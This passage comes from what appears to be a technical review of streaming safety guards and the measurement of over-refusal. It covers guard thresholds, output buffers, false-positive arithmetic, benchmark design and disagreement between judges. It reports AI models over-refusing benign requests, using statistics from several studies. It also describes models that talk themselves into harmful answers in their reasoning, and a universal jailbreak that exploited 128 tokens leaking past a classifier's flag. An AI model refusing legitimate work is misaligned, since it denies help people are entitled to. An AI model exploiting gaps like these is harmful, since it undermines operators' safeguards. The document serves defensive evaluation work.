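It could still have been reacting to the prompts, which differed from one prefix to the next. The split between 350 prefixes of unsafe origin and 150 of safe origin can't explain the result by itself. About 12% of all continuations were unsafe, so even if every unsafe one had come from the 350 prefixes of unsafe origin, their average rate would have been only 17%. But finer differences between prompts might explain it. Even in the group with the highest scores, more than half of the continuations were safe, so a guard that stopped every continuation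 in that group would be wrong more often than right.

The other experiment used only 16 starting points. Each was a prompt with a safe prefix from which three to five of eight continuations had been unsafe. From each starting point, the Sing Team sampled 24 different passages of 64 tokens, recorded SingProbe's score at the end of each passage, and sampled eight continuations from there. About 76% of the 3,072 continuations were unsafe. Dropping the half of the passages with the highest scores lowered this to 53%, as low as dropping the half with the most unsafe continuations would have. Dropping the highest-scoring 90% lowered it to 22%, while a perfect ranking would have brought it close to zero.

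With 24 passages for each prompt, differences between prompts matter much less in this experiment. But 64 tokens are enough to begin giving harmful instructions, so SingProbe may have detected harm that was already in the passage. The experiment with 500 prefixes excluded existing harm but did not hold the prompt constant, so neither experiment did both.

An experiment could test whether a guard detects risk from the response itself before any harmful content appears. Researchers would choose one model and a set of prompts that it sometimes answers harmfully and sometimes safely. They would sample many responses to each prompt, cut them all after the same number of tokens, and discard every prefix that already contained harmful content. They would then sample perhaps 64 continuations of each remaining prefix to estimate how often it leads to a harmful response, with a standard error of at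 most about 6 percentage points. Finally, they would check whether the guard gives higher scores to riskier prefixes, comparing only prefixes of responses to the same prompt.

Suppose that two harmless-looking prefixes of the same prompt have risks of 10% and 80%. Three idealised guards might score them like this:

| What the guard does | Score for the 10% prefix | Score for the 80% prefix |
|---|---|---|
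| Judges the prompt | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Detects harm already written | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Forecasts the outcome | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Only the forecasting guard ranks the two prefixes correctly. Over many such comparisons, the other two would do no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.5 within each prompt. The test doesn't require a threshold because it uses only the order of the scores.

Researchers could run the same test on reasoning traces to study self-jailbreaking. They would collect prefixes in which the model has recognised the harm but hasn't yet written anything dangerous, and check whether the guard gives higher scores to those that usually lead to compliance. Some of these differences may be invisible in the text, as with the switch from "I" to "the" that Zhang and colleagues tested. Running a text guard and a probe on the same prefixes would show how much the forecast depends on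 access to the model's activations.

Researchers could then have a second model continue the same prefixes. If the risks changed a lot while the guard's scores stayed the same, the guard would be predicting what models typically do after such an opening. The operator would then need to recalibrate it for each model.

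## What early stopping costs users with legitimate requests

Even a guard that forecasts risk perfectly will stop some responses that would have ended safely. A user with a legitimate question then loses the rest of the answer, sometimes mid-sentence. Lenin and colleagues give the examples of a security engineer who has to understand an exploit to patch it, a nurse checking overdose thresholds, and a historian writing about chemical attacks in the First World War. Harmful answers on these subjects use much the same vocabulary as helpful ones.

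### Too soon or too late

Lenin and colleagues point out that a streaming guard can make two timing errors. It can stop a response that would have stayed safe, or stop a harmful one only after the user has seen the harmful part. Lowering the threshold for stopping makes the first error more common and the second rarer, and raising it does the opposite.

The best threshold depends on how bad each error is. Suppose a guard estimates a probability *r* that a response will end up unsafe. Let *C* be the cost of stopping a safe response and *H* the cost of letting an unsafe one continue. Stopping is worthwhile if

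$$r H > (1 - r)\, C, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad r > \frac{C}{C + H}$$

If letting a harmful response through is nine times as bad as stopping a safe one, the guard should stop any response with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%, and about 99 of every 100 responses stopped near that threshold would have been safe. A threshold that low may be sensible for requests about biological weapons but not for rude jokes. Attackers who adapt their requests to evade a guard give operators another reason to set a low threshold, which also stops more safe responses to other users.

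Changing a guard's training can involve a similar trade-off. In an earlier training round, Lenin and colleagues compared the averaged HaloGuard model with the corrective model that went into it. The corrective model was better at catching harm that starts partway through a response, with an onset recall of 72.6% against the averaged model's 47.6%. But it did worse on the standard tests, with an F1 of 76.3% against 81.0%, so it gained about five points of onset recall for each point of F1 it lost. Lenin and colleagues released the averaged model, but suggest that an operator who cares most about catching harm early may prefer a version closer to the corrective model.

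F1 combines misses and false alarms, so these figures don't show how many more safe responses the corrective model would stop. Clearer evidence comes from the same project's relabelling experiment, which halved false positives but lowered recall by 17 points.

### What a short buffer buys

An operator can reduce the damage from late stops by displaying text slightly after the model writes it. If harm begins at token 200, the guard stops the response at token 212, and the operator holds the latest 16 tokens in a buffer, the user sees only the first 196 tokens, all harmless. Without the buffer, the user would have seen 13 harmful tokens. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, the buffer delays the start of the answer by about a third of a second, and the text then appears at normal speed.

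A buffer gives the guard time to wait for more evidence, though it doesn't prevent false stops by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that averages its raw scores, or logits, over 16 tokens during training. In deployment, the probe uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so a single odd token is unlikely to stop a response.

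Suppose the probe gives 15 tokens a logit of -4 and one token a logit of 6. On its own, the high logit corresponds to a 99.8% probability of harm, but the average of all 16 is about -3.4, which corresponds to 3%. Averaging also delays detection. If the response does turn harmful and every new token has a logit of 6, a simple 16-token average rises above zero only at the seventh harmful token. A 16-token buffer would hide all seven from the user.

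The buffer has to be longer if the guard checks less often. If the guard checks every 50 tokens, harmful text that begins just after one check can continue for almost 50 tokens before the next. Mishra and colleagues suggest holding back the start of the response until the first check and keeping a prompt guard for the most severe categories of harm.

The delay between an alarm and the stop also matters. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, methods that get a model to answer most of the dangerous questions in a field. One apparent universal jailbreak resulted from an implementation error that let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the output.

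Some operators accept late safety verdicts to keep their products fast. According to *Exstill* (2026), which reviews how leading developers screen traffic, OpenAI sometimes runs its slower safety model asynchronously, without holding the response until the check finishes. Users with legitimate requests notice no delay, but harmful text may reach other users before the verdict arrives.

### Why small error rates add up

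The best guard that Mishra and colleagues tested, a fine-tuned Llama Guard 3, had a precision of 74.9% and a recall of 87.6% on test data in which 3.56% of responses were harmful. Its false positive rate follows from these figures. With π for the share of harmful responses, *R* for recall and *P* for precision,

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\pi R}{1-\pi} \cdot \frac{1-P}{P} = \frac{0.0356 \times 0.876}{0.9644} \times \frac{0.251}{0.749} \approx 0.011$$

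So the guard wrongly flags about 1.1% of safe responses. Now suppose that only 0.1% of responses are harmful and both error rates stay the same. Out of a million responses:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 876 | 124 | 1,000 |
| Safe | about 10,800 | about 988,200 | 999,000 |

Precision falls to about 7.5%, so 12 of every 13 flags are wrong. The false positive rate would have to fall below 0.09%, a twelfth of what it was, for even half the flags to be right.

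The false positive rate might well be lower in everyday use. About half the prompts in this test are labeled malicious, and safe answers to such prompts are harder to classify than recipes or travel advice. The calculation also covers only one verdict on a complete response, whereas a streaming guard gives many verdicts as the response is generated.

If a guard has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each check and makes 20 checks, the share of safe responses it stops depends on how closely the errors are related. If the same 1% of responses set it off every time, the total is still 1%. If the errors are independent, it is

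$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

The real rate of false stops is between 1% and 18%, and probably well below 18%, because each check covers mostly the same text as the one before. If one response in 1,000 is harmful, this range would mean 10 to about 180 false stops for each harmful response.

Long answers are more likely to be stopped by mistake because the guard checks them more times. If it checks every 50 tokens, a 1,000-token answer gets 20 checks, while a 4,000-token answer, such as a long piece of code, gets 80. With independent errors, the chance of a false stop over 80 checks would be 55%. Users also wait longer for long answers, so a false stop can waste more of their time.

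Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by running the guard over whole safe responses and counting how many it stops at any point. Lenin and colleagues do this for HaloGuard 2.0, and the Sing Team does the equivalent for SingProbe by using each response's highest score. Their false positive rates therefore include the effect of repeated checks.

### Easy tests and hard tests

*SingProbe Technical Report* reports some of the lowest false positive rates for any streaming guard. The Sing Team had two Ling models answer questions from five ordinary datasets. On average, SingProbe flagged 0.04% of the smaller model's responses and 0.01% of the larger model's.

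Three of the five datasets contain mathematics or programming problems, and a fourth contains elementary science questions. SingProbe flagged no responses to the mathematics and programming problems. On the fifth, a collection of general instructions called databricks-dolly-15k, the rates were 0.14% and 0.07%. The test also barely distinguishes good guards from weaker ones, since the version of the probe trained with uniform weights had the same average of 0.01% despite being clearly worse at locating harmful tokens. These results show that SingProbe would rarely interrupt someone's algebra homework, but they provide little information about how often it would interrupt the nurse or the security engineer.

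HaloGuard 2.0 has much higher rates on safety tests, where many of the safe responses deal with dangerous subjects:

| Test | Share of responses that are unsafe | Safe responses wrongly flagged | Unsafe responses missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 50.0% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| WildGuardTest | 16.7% | 4.9% | 30.1% |
| XSTest-Response | 17.5% | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| SafeRLHF | 55.2% | 17.7% | 21.1% |
| BeaverTails | 57.4% | 18.3% | 19.4% |
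| Aegis 2.0 | 48.5% | 27.0% | 7.9% |

The same guard with the same stopping rule can thus wrongly flag anywhere from none to more than a quarter of the safe responses. Some of the flags counted as errors may be right. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors by an intermediate version of the guard and attributed 19.4% to wrong labels in the tests and 18.1% to differences in policy, with some overlap. About two thirds were genuine mistakes, including some where the guard reacted to a harmless use of a word, such as "shoot" in an answer about photography.

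False alarms are also more common in some languages than in others. The multilingual version of HaloGuard wrongly flagged 4.7% of safe responses in English, 10.0% in Thai and 12.8% in Hindi. It also missed more harmful responses in Thai and Hindi than in English, so a different threshold would not fix both problems.

Accuracy can hide differences between guards when few responses are harmful. On the larger Ling model's answers to XSTest prompts, SingProbe and Qwen3Guard-Stream had the same accuracy, 98.7%, but SingProbe's F1 was 54% and Qwen3Guard-Stream's was 26%.

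### What happened on real traffic

The first prototype that Sharma and colleagues tested was very hard to jailbreak but refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a commercial product. For the next version, they expanded the description of permitted content, retrained the classifiers and limited how many false alarms they would accept. On conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot use, the whole system could raise the false-positive rate by at most 0.5 percentage points in longer conversations and could wrongly flag at most 5% of single questions. Within those limits, they chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks.

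The new system, which covered only chemical weapons, reduced the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to below 5%. It increased the cost of running the model by 23.7% and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. That rise in refusals is a rough estimate because it amounts to only about 19 conversations. Anthropic later described it as an increase in refusals of harmless queries, which is reasonable because few of 5,000 random conversations are likely to be about making chemical weapons.

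Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the increase in false positives was more noticeable on chemistry-related queries, so the average understates the effect on people who ask about chemistry. The false positive rate also rose when the method covered more subjects. With rules for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it was about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues then compared four designs to make the system cheaper and harder to evade. The last-generation system used one classifier for prompts and another for responses. An exchange classifier reads each response together with its prompt. In the two-stage cascade, a small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The production system replaces the small classifier with a probe on the chat model's activations.

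| System | Computing cost, relative to the last generation | Share of production queries refused | Serious vulnerabilities found per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Production system | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

A serious vulnerability here means an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. The production system's figure is based on one such attack, found in about 198,000 queries.

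Cunningham and colleagues' comparison of the four systems, which counts refusals per query throughout, shows that the production system's refusal rate is about a third lower than the last generation's. They also contrast its rate of 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, which would be a reduction of almost 90%, but the two figures aren't comparable. The earlier one counts additional refusals per conversation, the later one counts refusals per query, and a conversation can contain many queries. The production system refuses about 140 more queries per million than the two-stage cascade. Its great advantage is that it needs little extra computation, which *Exstill* puts at roughly 1% of what the chat model needs.

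The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment, a trial in which the system scored a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, beginning in December 2025, without acting on its verdicts. *Exstill* describes the figure as the share of harmless queries refused, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, including any that should have been. The system would therefore have wrongly refused at most about one in 2,000 queries.

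Whether most refusals were mistakes depends on how common dangerous requests are, which Anthropic hasn't published. If one query in 10,000 were a genuine attempt to get help with such weapons, at most 20% of the refusals would be correct, and if one in 100,000 were, at most 2% would be. Either way, very few users would be refused.

The two stages explain much of the low refusal rate. Out of every 10,000 queries, the probe passed about 550 to the larger classifier, and the system refused five. More than 99% of the queries the probe flagged received only a second check, which the user would never notice. Scientists may benefit less than other users, because in an earlier comparison the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

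### When the margin is wide

Anthropic accepted many more false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, because the model was far more capable in cybersecurity and biology. At launch, it reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct triggers and counts sessions rather than queries, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.05%.

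Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign. With this "safety margin", a small jailbreak may unlock only something in the margin and not the dangerous capabilities beyond it. In the formula above, Anthropic treats *H* as very large compared with *C*. It made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

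After researchers at Amazon found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities, Anthropic trained another classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledges that this classifier also flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic also says that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The fix therefore made the model somewhat less convenient for programmers and probably added little safety.

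The margin was widest in biology, where Anthropic initially blocked almost every query. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a retrained classifier that reduced biology-related switches to another model by about 85% in the company's tests. Users should now have less trouble getting help with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork.

Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the safeguards. Anthropic counts a false positive only when a classifier fires on content it wasn't meant to cover, and it is meant to cover these subjects. A vaccine researcher who has to grow a pathogen may therefore have a legitimate request blocked, and the block won't add to the false positive rate. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. As a partial remedy, the company verifies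 life scientists and gives them access to models with more permissive safeguards.

The system card for the later Fable 5.1 reports a similar compromise. It says the model's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic attributes this difference from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1's greater ability in cybersecurity.

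### Alternatives to stopping

When a classifier fires on Fable 5, the request goes to a less capable Claude model instead of being blocked. After a false alarm, the user therefore loses only the difference in quality between the two models' answers. This lowers *C* in the formula, which justifies a lower threshold. The difference may be small for someone asking about a symptom, but a researcher who needs the stronger model may lose most of the answer's value. The approach is safe only if the weaker model can't provide the same dangerous help.

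Rollback has the same model try again. Hu, Huang and colleagues developed *CARE* (2025), which Mishra and colleagues describe as a framework that detects unsafe text, rolls back and intervenes while the model is generating. The detector is Qwen3Guard-Stream. After a false alarm, the user may get a slightly delayed answer in different words instead of no answer. The operator still needs to hold text in a buffer before showing it, because the user may already have read text that is later deleted from the screen.

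Rollback works best against false alarms caused by the wording of a particular attempt. If each attempt at a safe answer has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, two in a row occur once in 10,000 cases. But if the guard is reacting to the prompt, every attempt will set it off, and the user will wait longer for the same block. The base version of HaloGuard flagged both the safe and the harmful response in nearly half of the matched pairs, so retrying with that guard would often have been useless.

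Retries can also let more harm through. Suppose a model gives a harmful response on every attempt, and the guard catches 87.6% of them, like the best guard that Mishra and colleagues tested. With a single attempt, 12.4% of the harmful responses get past the guard. If the system allows three retries and the guard's misses are independent, the chance that one of the four attempts gets through is

$$1 - 0.876^4 \approx 41\%$$

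The operator can limit this risk by allowing only a few retries or by changing what the model does after the rollback, as CARE's intervention is meant to do. A plain retry is most useful when the model was already likely to answer safely.

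## Why refusal and over-refusal are hard to measure together

A safeguard that stops more harmful answers may also deny more people legitimate help, so a fair test has to count both errors. Researchers measure them with the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful prompts a model complies with, and the over-refusal rate, which is the share of benign prompts it refuses. Neither rate means much alone, because a model can get a perfect 0% attack success rate by refusing everything, or a perfect 0% over-refusal rate by answering everything, without distinguishing harmful prompts from benign ones.

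### Two systems with the same average

Averaging the two rates seems an easy fix, but it hides which error a system makes. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri and colleagues measured both rates for models fine-tuned on STAR-1, the set of 1,000 safety examples from which Yong and Bach took their 50. Two of these models ended up with exactly the same average:

| System | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate | Average |
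|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with STAR-1 | 41.0% | 45.5% | 43.25% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with STAR-1 | 71.7% | 14.8% | 43.25% |
| A model that refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| A model that answers everything | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Out of 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, the Qwen model complied with about 31 fewer harmful prompts than the other model and refused about 31 more benign ones. An operator who considers a harmful answer ten times as bad as a mistaken refusal would much prefer the Qwen model, while one who worries mainly about turning users away would choose the other.

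The two models started on opposite sides of this average. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B averaged 46.5% (86.9% attack success and 6.0% over-refusal), so STAR-1 improved it slightly. GPT-OSS-20B averaged 35.7% (26.5% attack success and 44.9% over-refusal), so the same data made it clearly worse by this measure.

### What the benchmarks contain

Researchers usually take the two rates from different benchmarks. Four of the most common are:

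| Benchmark | Harmful prompts | Benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 313, in six categories of misuse | None |
| SORRY-Bench | 440, in 44 narrow categories | None |
| XSTest | 200, as contrasts to the benign ones | 250 that sound dangerous |
| OR-Bench | About 600 | About 80,000 that look harmful, including a hard subset of 1,319 |

SORRY-Bench compares more than 50 models and checks its automated judges against over 7,000 human annotations, according to Mishra and colleagues. XSTest and OR-Bench contain both harmful and benign prompts, but many researchers use only the benign ones. *CompassDPO* (2026), which proposes a safety training method, uses both. It measures over-refusal on OR-Bench's hard subset and attack success on its harmful subset, giving the judge the benchmark's own instructions.

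Some of the test sets used to measure over-refusal are small. If a model refuses 10 of XSTest's 250 benign prompts, its over-refusal rate is 4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 7%. A remedy for self-jailbreaking could double that rate without the test reliably detecting the increase.

The main problem, even with larger sets, is that people chose the prompts to be difficult. Ri and colleagues left out the standard benchmarks of harmful requests because their models already did too well on them. They instead used 2,000 disguised requests from WildJailbreak and 500 expert-written prompts from FORTRESS, a benchmark on threats to national security and public safety. Their 2,885 benign prompts came from OR-Bench's hard subset, FalseReject and CoCoNot, which all test whether models refuse needlessly.

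Phi-4-Reasoning with Progressive Self-Reflection refused 67.3% of these harmful prompts and 70.6% of the benign ones. That is slightly worse than chance at telling the two apart, but the harmful prompts were written to seem acceptable and the benign ones to seem alarming. The same model might do very well if the harmful prompts were StrongREJECT's blunt requests and the benign ones were questions about recipes. Each rate depends on the prompts used, and there is no natural way to weight the two rates to get a single measure of judgment.

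The harmful and benign prompts can also differ in style. WildJailbreak's prompts often contain an elaborate scenario, while many benign test prompts are a single question, so a model could tell them apart by form without understanding what would be dangerous. Drawing both kinds of prompt from the same source reduces this problem. *SLIM* (2026), which describes a way to merge several fine-tuned models, uses 749 harmful and 940 benign prompts from the WildGuard test set. Of the benign prompts, 451 are adversarial in form, so a model can't identify the harmful requests by elaborate wording alone.

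### Answers that fit neither label

Even with ideal prompts, someone has to decide what counts as a refusal. Lenin and colleagues classified 73.3% of the responses in their main training set as compliant, 19.7% as refusals, and 7.0% as mixed, meaning they partly refused and partly complied. The mixed group contains more than 33,000 responses. The safety labels depend only on content, not on whether the response complied or refused.

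Yong and Bach used a similar rule for StrongREJECT, instructing the judge to score a response's content and ignore its tone or apparent willingness to help. This matters for self-jailbreaking because a program that searched for phrases of disapproval might have counted the answer about a white supremacist website as a refusal, since it opened with a disclaimer. The program might have done the same with many answers in the warning category that Mao and colleagues describe.

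On benign prompts the definitions vary even more. *EOPSA* (2026), on another safety training method, counts a benign request as answered only if the response is direct, comprehensive and free of unwarranted warnings. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) instead compares a response's opening with a list of standard refusals, and counts a close match as a refusal whatever comes next. Take a user who asks how to kill a Python process:

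| Response | *EOPSA* | *Dialectics of Alignment* |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the command | Answered | Answered |
| Gives the command, then adds a needless warning | Refused | Answered |
| Opens with a standard refusal, then gives the command | Refused | Refused |
| Declines | Refused | Refused |

The user gets the command in three of the four cases. Suppose a model began every response by apologising and declining, then answered in full. If a researcher judged responses to harmful prompts by their content and responses to benign prompts by their opening, the model's attack success rate and over-refusal rate would both be 100%.

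A model's measured over-refusal rate can depend heavily on whether partial help counts as refusal. *OPIUM* (2026) tests a method that adjusts a model's activations to make it refuse harmful requests without refusing too many harmless ones. A judge sorted responses to 318 benign but alarming prompts into direct refusal, safe partial compliance and full compliance. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B complied fully 61.3% of the time and at least partly 94.3%. Its over-refusal rate is therefore 5.7% if partial help counts as compliance and 38.7% if it counts as refusal.

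*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of many models, also labels responses as refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. It acknowledges that the line between the first two depends on the judge when an answer starts with a safety warning. It therefore merges them into one "safe" group for most of its measures. This makes the results less dependent on the judge, but it also counts a needless refusal the same as a useful answer.

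### When judges disagree

Human judges disagree too. Mishra and colleagues had two people and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite label the same 1,050 prompt-response pairs. The first person called 161 harmful, the second 103, and Gemini 163. From these totals and the published agreement rates, one can work out how many pairs each two judges both called harmful:

| Judges | Same label | Cohen's kappa | Both said harmful |
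|---|---|---|---|
| First and second person | 92.6% | 0.66 | 93 |
| First person and Gemini | 95.4% | 0.83 | 138 |
| Second person and Gemini | 92.6% | 0.67 | 94 |

The two people and Gemini all gave the same label to 948 pairs, or 90.3%, but most of the pairs were plainly harmless and so easy to agree on. At least one of the two people called 171 pairs harmful, and both did so for only 93 of those, or 54%. Applying the second person's standard throughout would have given over a third fewer harmful responses than applying Gemini's.

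Treating one person's labels as the truth and the other's as predictions gives an F1 of 0.70. The best guard in the same study reached 0.81 against Gemini's labels, on test data with a smaller share of harmful responses, which usually makes a high F1 harder to achieve. But the guard learned from Gemini's labels, so part of its score reflects how well it copies Gemini's standard, and the higher score doesn't necessarily make it a better judge than a person.

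The ProbGuard study found a larger disagreement. Huang and colleagues gave several judges 1,000 responses from the PKU safety dataset, half of which the dataset labels safe. Of the responses labeled safe, GPT-5 flagged 41.4% as unsafe, Gemini 3 Pro 39.2% and DeepSeek-R1 49.0%. CalibEval, the team's own small judge, flagged 5.8%. Huang and colleagues treat the dataset's labels as correct, and by that measure the large models flag far too many safe responses. But the three models come from different companies and flagged responses at similar rates, so they may be applying a stricter standard than the dataset's annotators did.

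Huang and colleagues then used GPT-5 to decide whether jailbreaks had succeeded against ProbGuard and its competitors. If a judge flags a share *a* of unsafe responses and a share *b* of safe ones, and *p* is the true share of unsafe responses, the share it flags overall is

$$q = a p + b(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{q-b}{a-b}$$

On the PKU responses, GPT-5 had *a* = 0.996 and *b* = 0.414. With no defence in place, it counted 53.8% of the AdvBench attacks as successful, which this formula would correct to about 21%. But for HarmBench, where it counted 37.8%, the formula gives an impossible -6%. GPT-5 must therefore have flagged a smaller share of the safe responses on HarmBench than on the PKU data, probably because many were plain refusals that any judge can recognise. So a judge's error rate on one set of responses can't be used to correct its verdicts on another.

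Comparisons between methods may be more reliable than the absolute figures. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce over-refusal, scores the safety of the same methods with both Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service. The absolute scores differed, but the methods ranked in the same order. The paper also measures compliance with benign prompts using a keyword filter and two GPT models, and describes the results as consistent. A stable ranking helps a researcher choose between training methods, but an operator who has to set a threshold or estimate how many customers a guard will interrupt needs the absolute rates.

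### When the label is wrong

In their error review, Lenin and colleagues attributed 19.4% of the apparent errors to wrong labels in the test itself and 18.1% to differences in policy. The policy cases have no correct answer that everyone would accept, because a response may break one company's rules and follow another's. The reviewers used the rules they had written for their own guard.

Such a review also looks only at cases where the guard and the label disagree. If a label is wrong and the guard makes the same mistake, the verdict is scored as correct and nobody checks it. Correcting only the labels that counted against the guard would therefore inflate its score. A fairer review would also check a random sample of the verdicts scored as correct, ideally without showing reviewers the guard's verdicts.

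### Measuring thinking and defences on both rates

Ri and colleagues reduced the influence of any one judge by taking a vote among four guard models (WildGuard, Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian and GPT-OSS-Safeguard). They counted a two-two tie as compliance, which raises the attack success rate and lowers the over-refusal rate. When comparing defences, they instead used the share of votes for refusal, so a tie counted as half a refusal.

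Taking a vote among the four guards reduces the effect of errors that only one of them makes, but not of errors they all share. Even with the vote, the attack success rate in this study measures compliance rather than harm.

Counting both rates changes the apparent effect of reasoning. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both benign and harmful prompts. GPT-OSS-20B showed the opposite effect. A researcher who tested Qwen3-8B only on harmful prompts would conclude that reasoning made it less safe, as Mao and colleagues found, but testing it only on benign prompts would lead to the conclusion that reasoning made it more helpful.

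The results for defences are similarly mixed. Ri and colleagues tested nine defences on each of the four models, and none of the 36 combinations reduced both attack success and over-refusal. One method, R1-ACT, trains models on traces that include an explicit assessment of harm. It raised over-refusal in all four models and attack success in three. Ri and colleagues conclude that defences mostly shift models along the trade-off between the two rates, usually towards over-refusal.

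But two defences that both raise over-refusal can still differ in how well the model distinguishes harmful prompts from benign ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, has a measure for this. If *H* is the share of harmful prompts refused and *B* the share of benign ones,

$$d' = z(H) - z(B)$$

where *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Suppose a model has an internal level of alarm that follows bell curves of equal width for harmful and benign prompts, and refuses above some threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both *H* and *B* but leaves *d′* unchanged. Only better discrimination raises it. Applied to the published rates for Qwen3-8B, the formula gives:

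| Training | Harmful prompts refused | Benign prompts refused | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 13.1% | 6.0% | 0.43 |
| STAR-1 | 59.0% | 45.5% | 0.34 |
| SafeKey | 43.7% | 28.0% | 0.42 |
| ThinkSafe | 69.1% | 44.6% | 0.63 |
| RAPO | 65.3% | 35.0% | 0.78 |

ThinkSafe trains a model on its own safety reasoning, produced while researchers steered it towards refusal, and RAPO rewards a model for matching the amount of safety analysis to the prompt's risk. By this measure, STAR-1 and SafeKey mainly made Qwen3-8B more likely to refuse, while ThinkSafe and RAPO also made it somewhat better at choosing what to refuse. The measure assumes bell curves, and a model that refuses a third of these benign prompts is still hard to recommend. Even so, the conclusion that defences only move models along a trade-off seems too strong for RAPO.

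The same method can also score differently in different studies. *STAR-S* (2026), which trains models to reason about written safety rules, reports that STAR-1 has a low over-refusal rate but poor safety. In tests by Ri and colleagues, STAR-1 led to over-refusal rates between 45% and 50% in three of the four models. The two studies used different models and prompts, so both results may be right.

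In *STAR-S*, removing the general rules from the rule set for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model hardly changed the jailbreak safety score, which fell from 93.6 to 92.9, but raised the over-refusal rate from 11.6% to 15.9%. A team that measured only safety might have concluded that the general rules had almost no effect.

### Which remedies for self-jailbreaking reported over-refusal

The two original studies of self-jailbreaking report no over-refusal rate for their remedies. Yong and Bach, like Mao and colleagues, tested their retrained models on harmful prompts and reasoning tasks. A model could do well on both and still refuse every question that mentions a drug, including a nurse's question about overdoses.

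The results for STAR-1 are a reason to check how often Yong and Bach's model refuses benign prompts. Yong and Bach used only 50 STAR-1 examples, so their model may refuse far fewer benign prompts than the models Ri and colleagues tested, but nobody has published its refusal rate on them.

The papers on three later remedies (Self-ReSET, SafeRemind and the early activation edit in *REACT*) did report refusals of harmless prompts, but on easier tests than the one Ri and colleagues used.

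### Scoring both errors and grading partial help

Several recent proposals combine the two rates into one score. *SLIM* uses a balanced safety score:

$$S_{\text{bal}} = \frac{R_h + (100 - R_b)}{2}$$

Here $R_h$ is the percentage of harmful prompts refused and $R_b$ is the percentage of benign prompts refused. If every response that isn't a refusal counts as compliance, the score equals 100 minus the average of the two error rates. This improves on scoring harmful prompts alone, because a model that refuses everything gets 50 instead of 100. But both STAR-1 models from the earlier example would get 56.75, so the two refusal rates still have to appear beside the score.

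Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, also urge researchers to judge jailbreak defences on both safety and over-refusal. They trace the conflict to the models' activations, where benign prompts that models wrongly refuse are hard to distinguish from malicious ones. If so, pushing a model harder towards refusal will make it refuse more of both. In *OPIUM*, for example, steering Qwen2.5-7B towards refusal reduced attack success from 32.5% to 14.1%, but also reduced full compliance with benign prompts from 56.3% to 38.4%. The *OPIUM* method raised full compliance to 61.3%, but attack success rose to 27.5%, reversing most of the safety gain.

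OpenAI's safe completions address a different problem, which is that a yes-or-no label can't reward a good partial answer. In the training method that Yuan and colleagues described, the reward is helpfulness times safety, *h* × *s*. Suppose a user asks how to ignite a firework material from a distance, and the model could respond in three ways:

| Response | Helpfulness *h* | Safety *s* | Reward |
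|---|---|---|---|
| Exact parts and settings | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| General principles, safety standards and advice to use a licensed operator | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

An ordinary test would have to label the middle response as either a refusal or compliance. Under the product, the middle response earns a reward and both extremes score zero, which suits dual-use questions. If *h* measured only how far the response did what the user asked, the product would be a poor measure for plainly malicious requests, because a refusal and a full set of instructions would both score zero. OpenAI therefore also gives credit for a reasoned refusal that offers safe alternatives. Researchers who use the product as a test score should still report *s* separately, because an average reward doesn't show how many zeros came from dangerous answers.

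Partial help also makes early stopping harder to evaluate. A model trained on safe completions may discuss a dangerous subject in general terms for several paragraphs and leave out the details. A guard that has learned to expect either a refusal or a procedure may mistake such a response for the start of a procedure and stop it. None of the guard tests so far reports separate results for this kind of answer.

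### When a guard and a model both say no

A refusal by the model and a stop by the guard may look the same to a user, but researchers usually count them in different studies. Model tests measure over-refusal on benign prompts, while guard tests measure false positives on safe responses, many of which are refusals, so adding the two rates does not give the overall rate of over-refusal.

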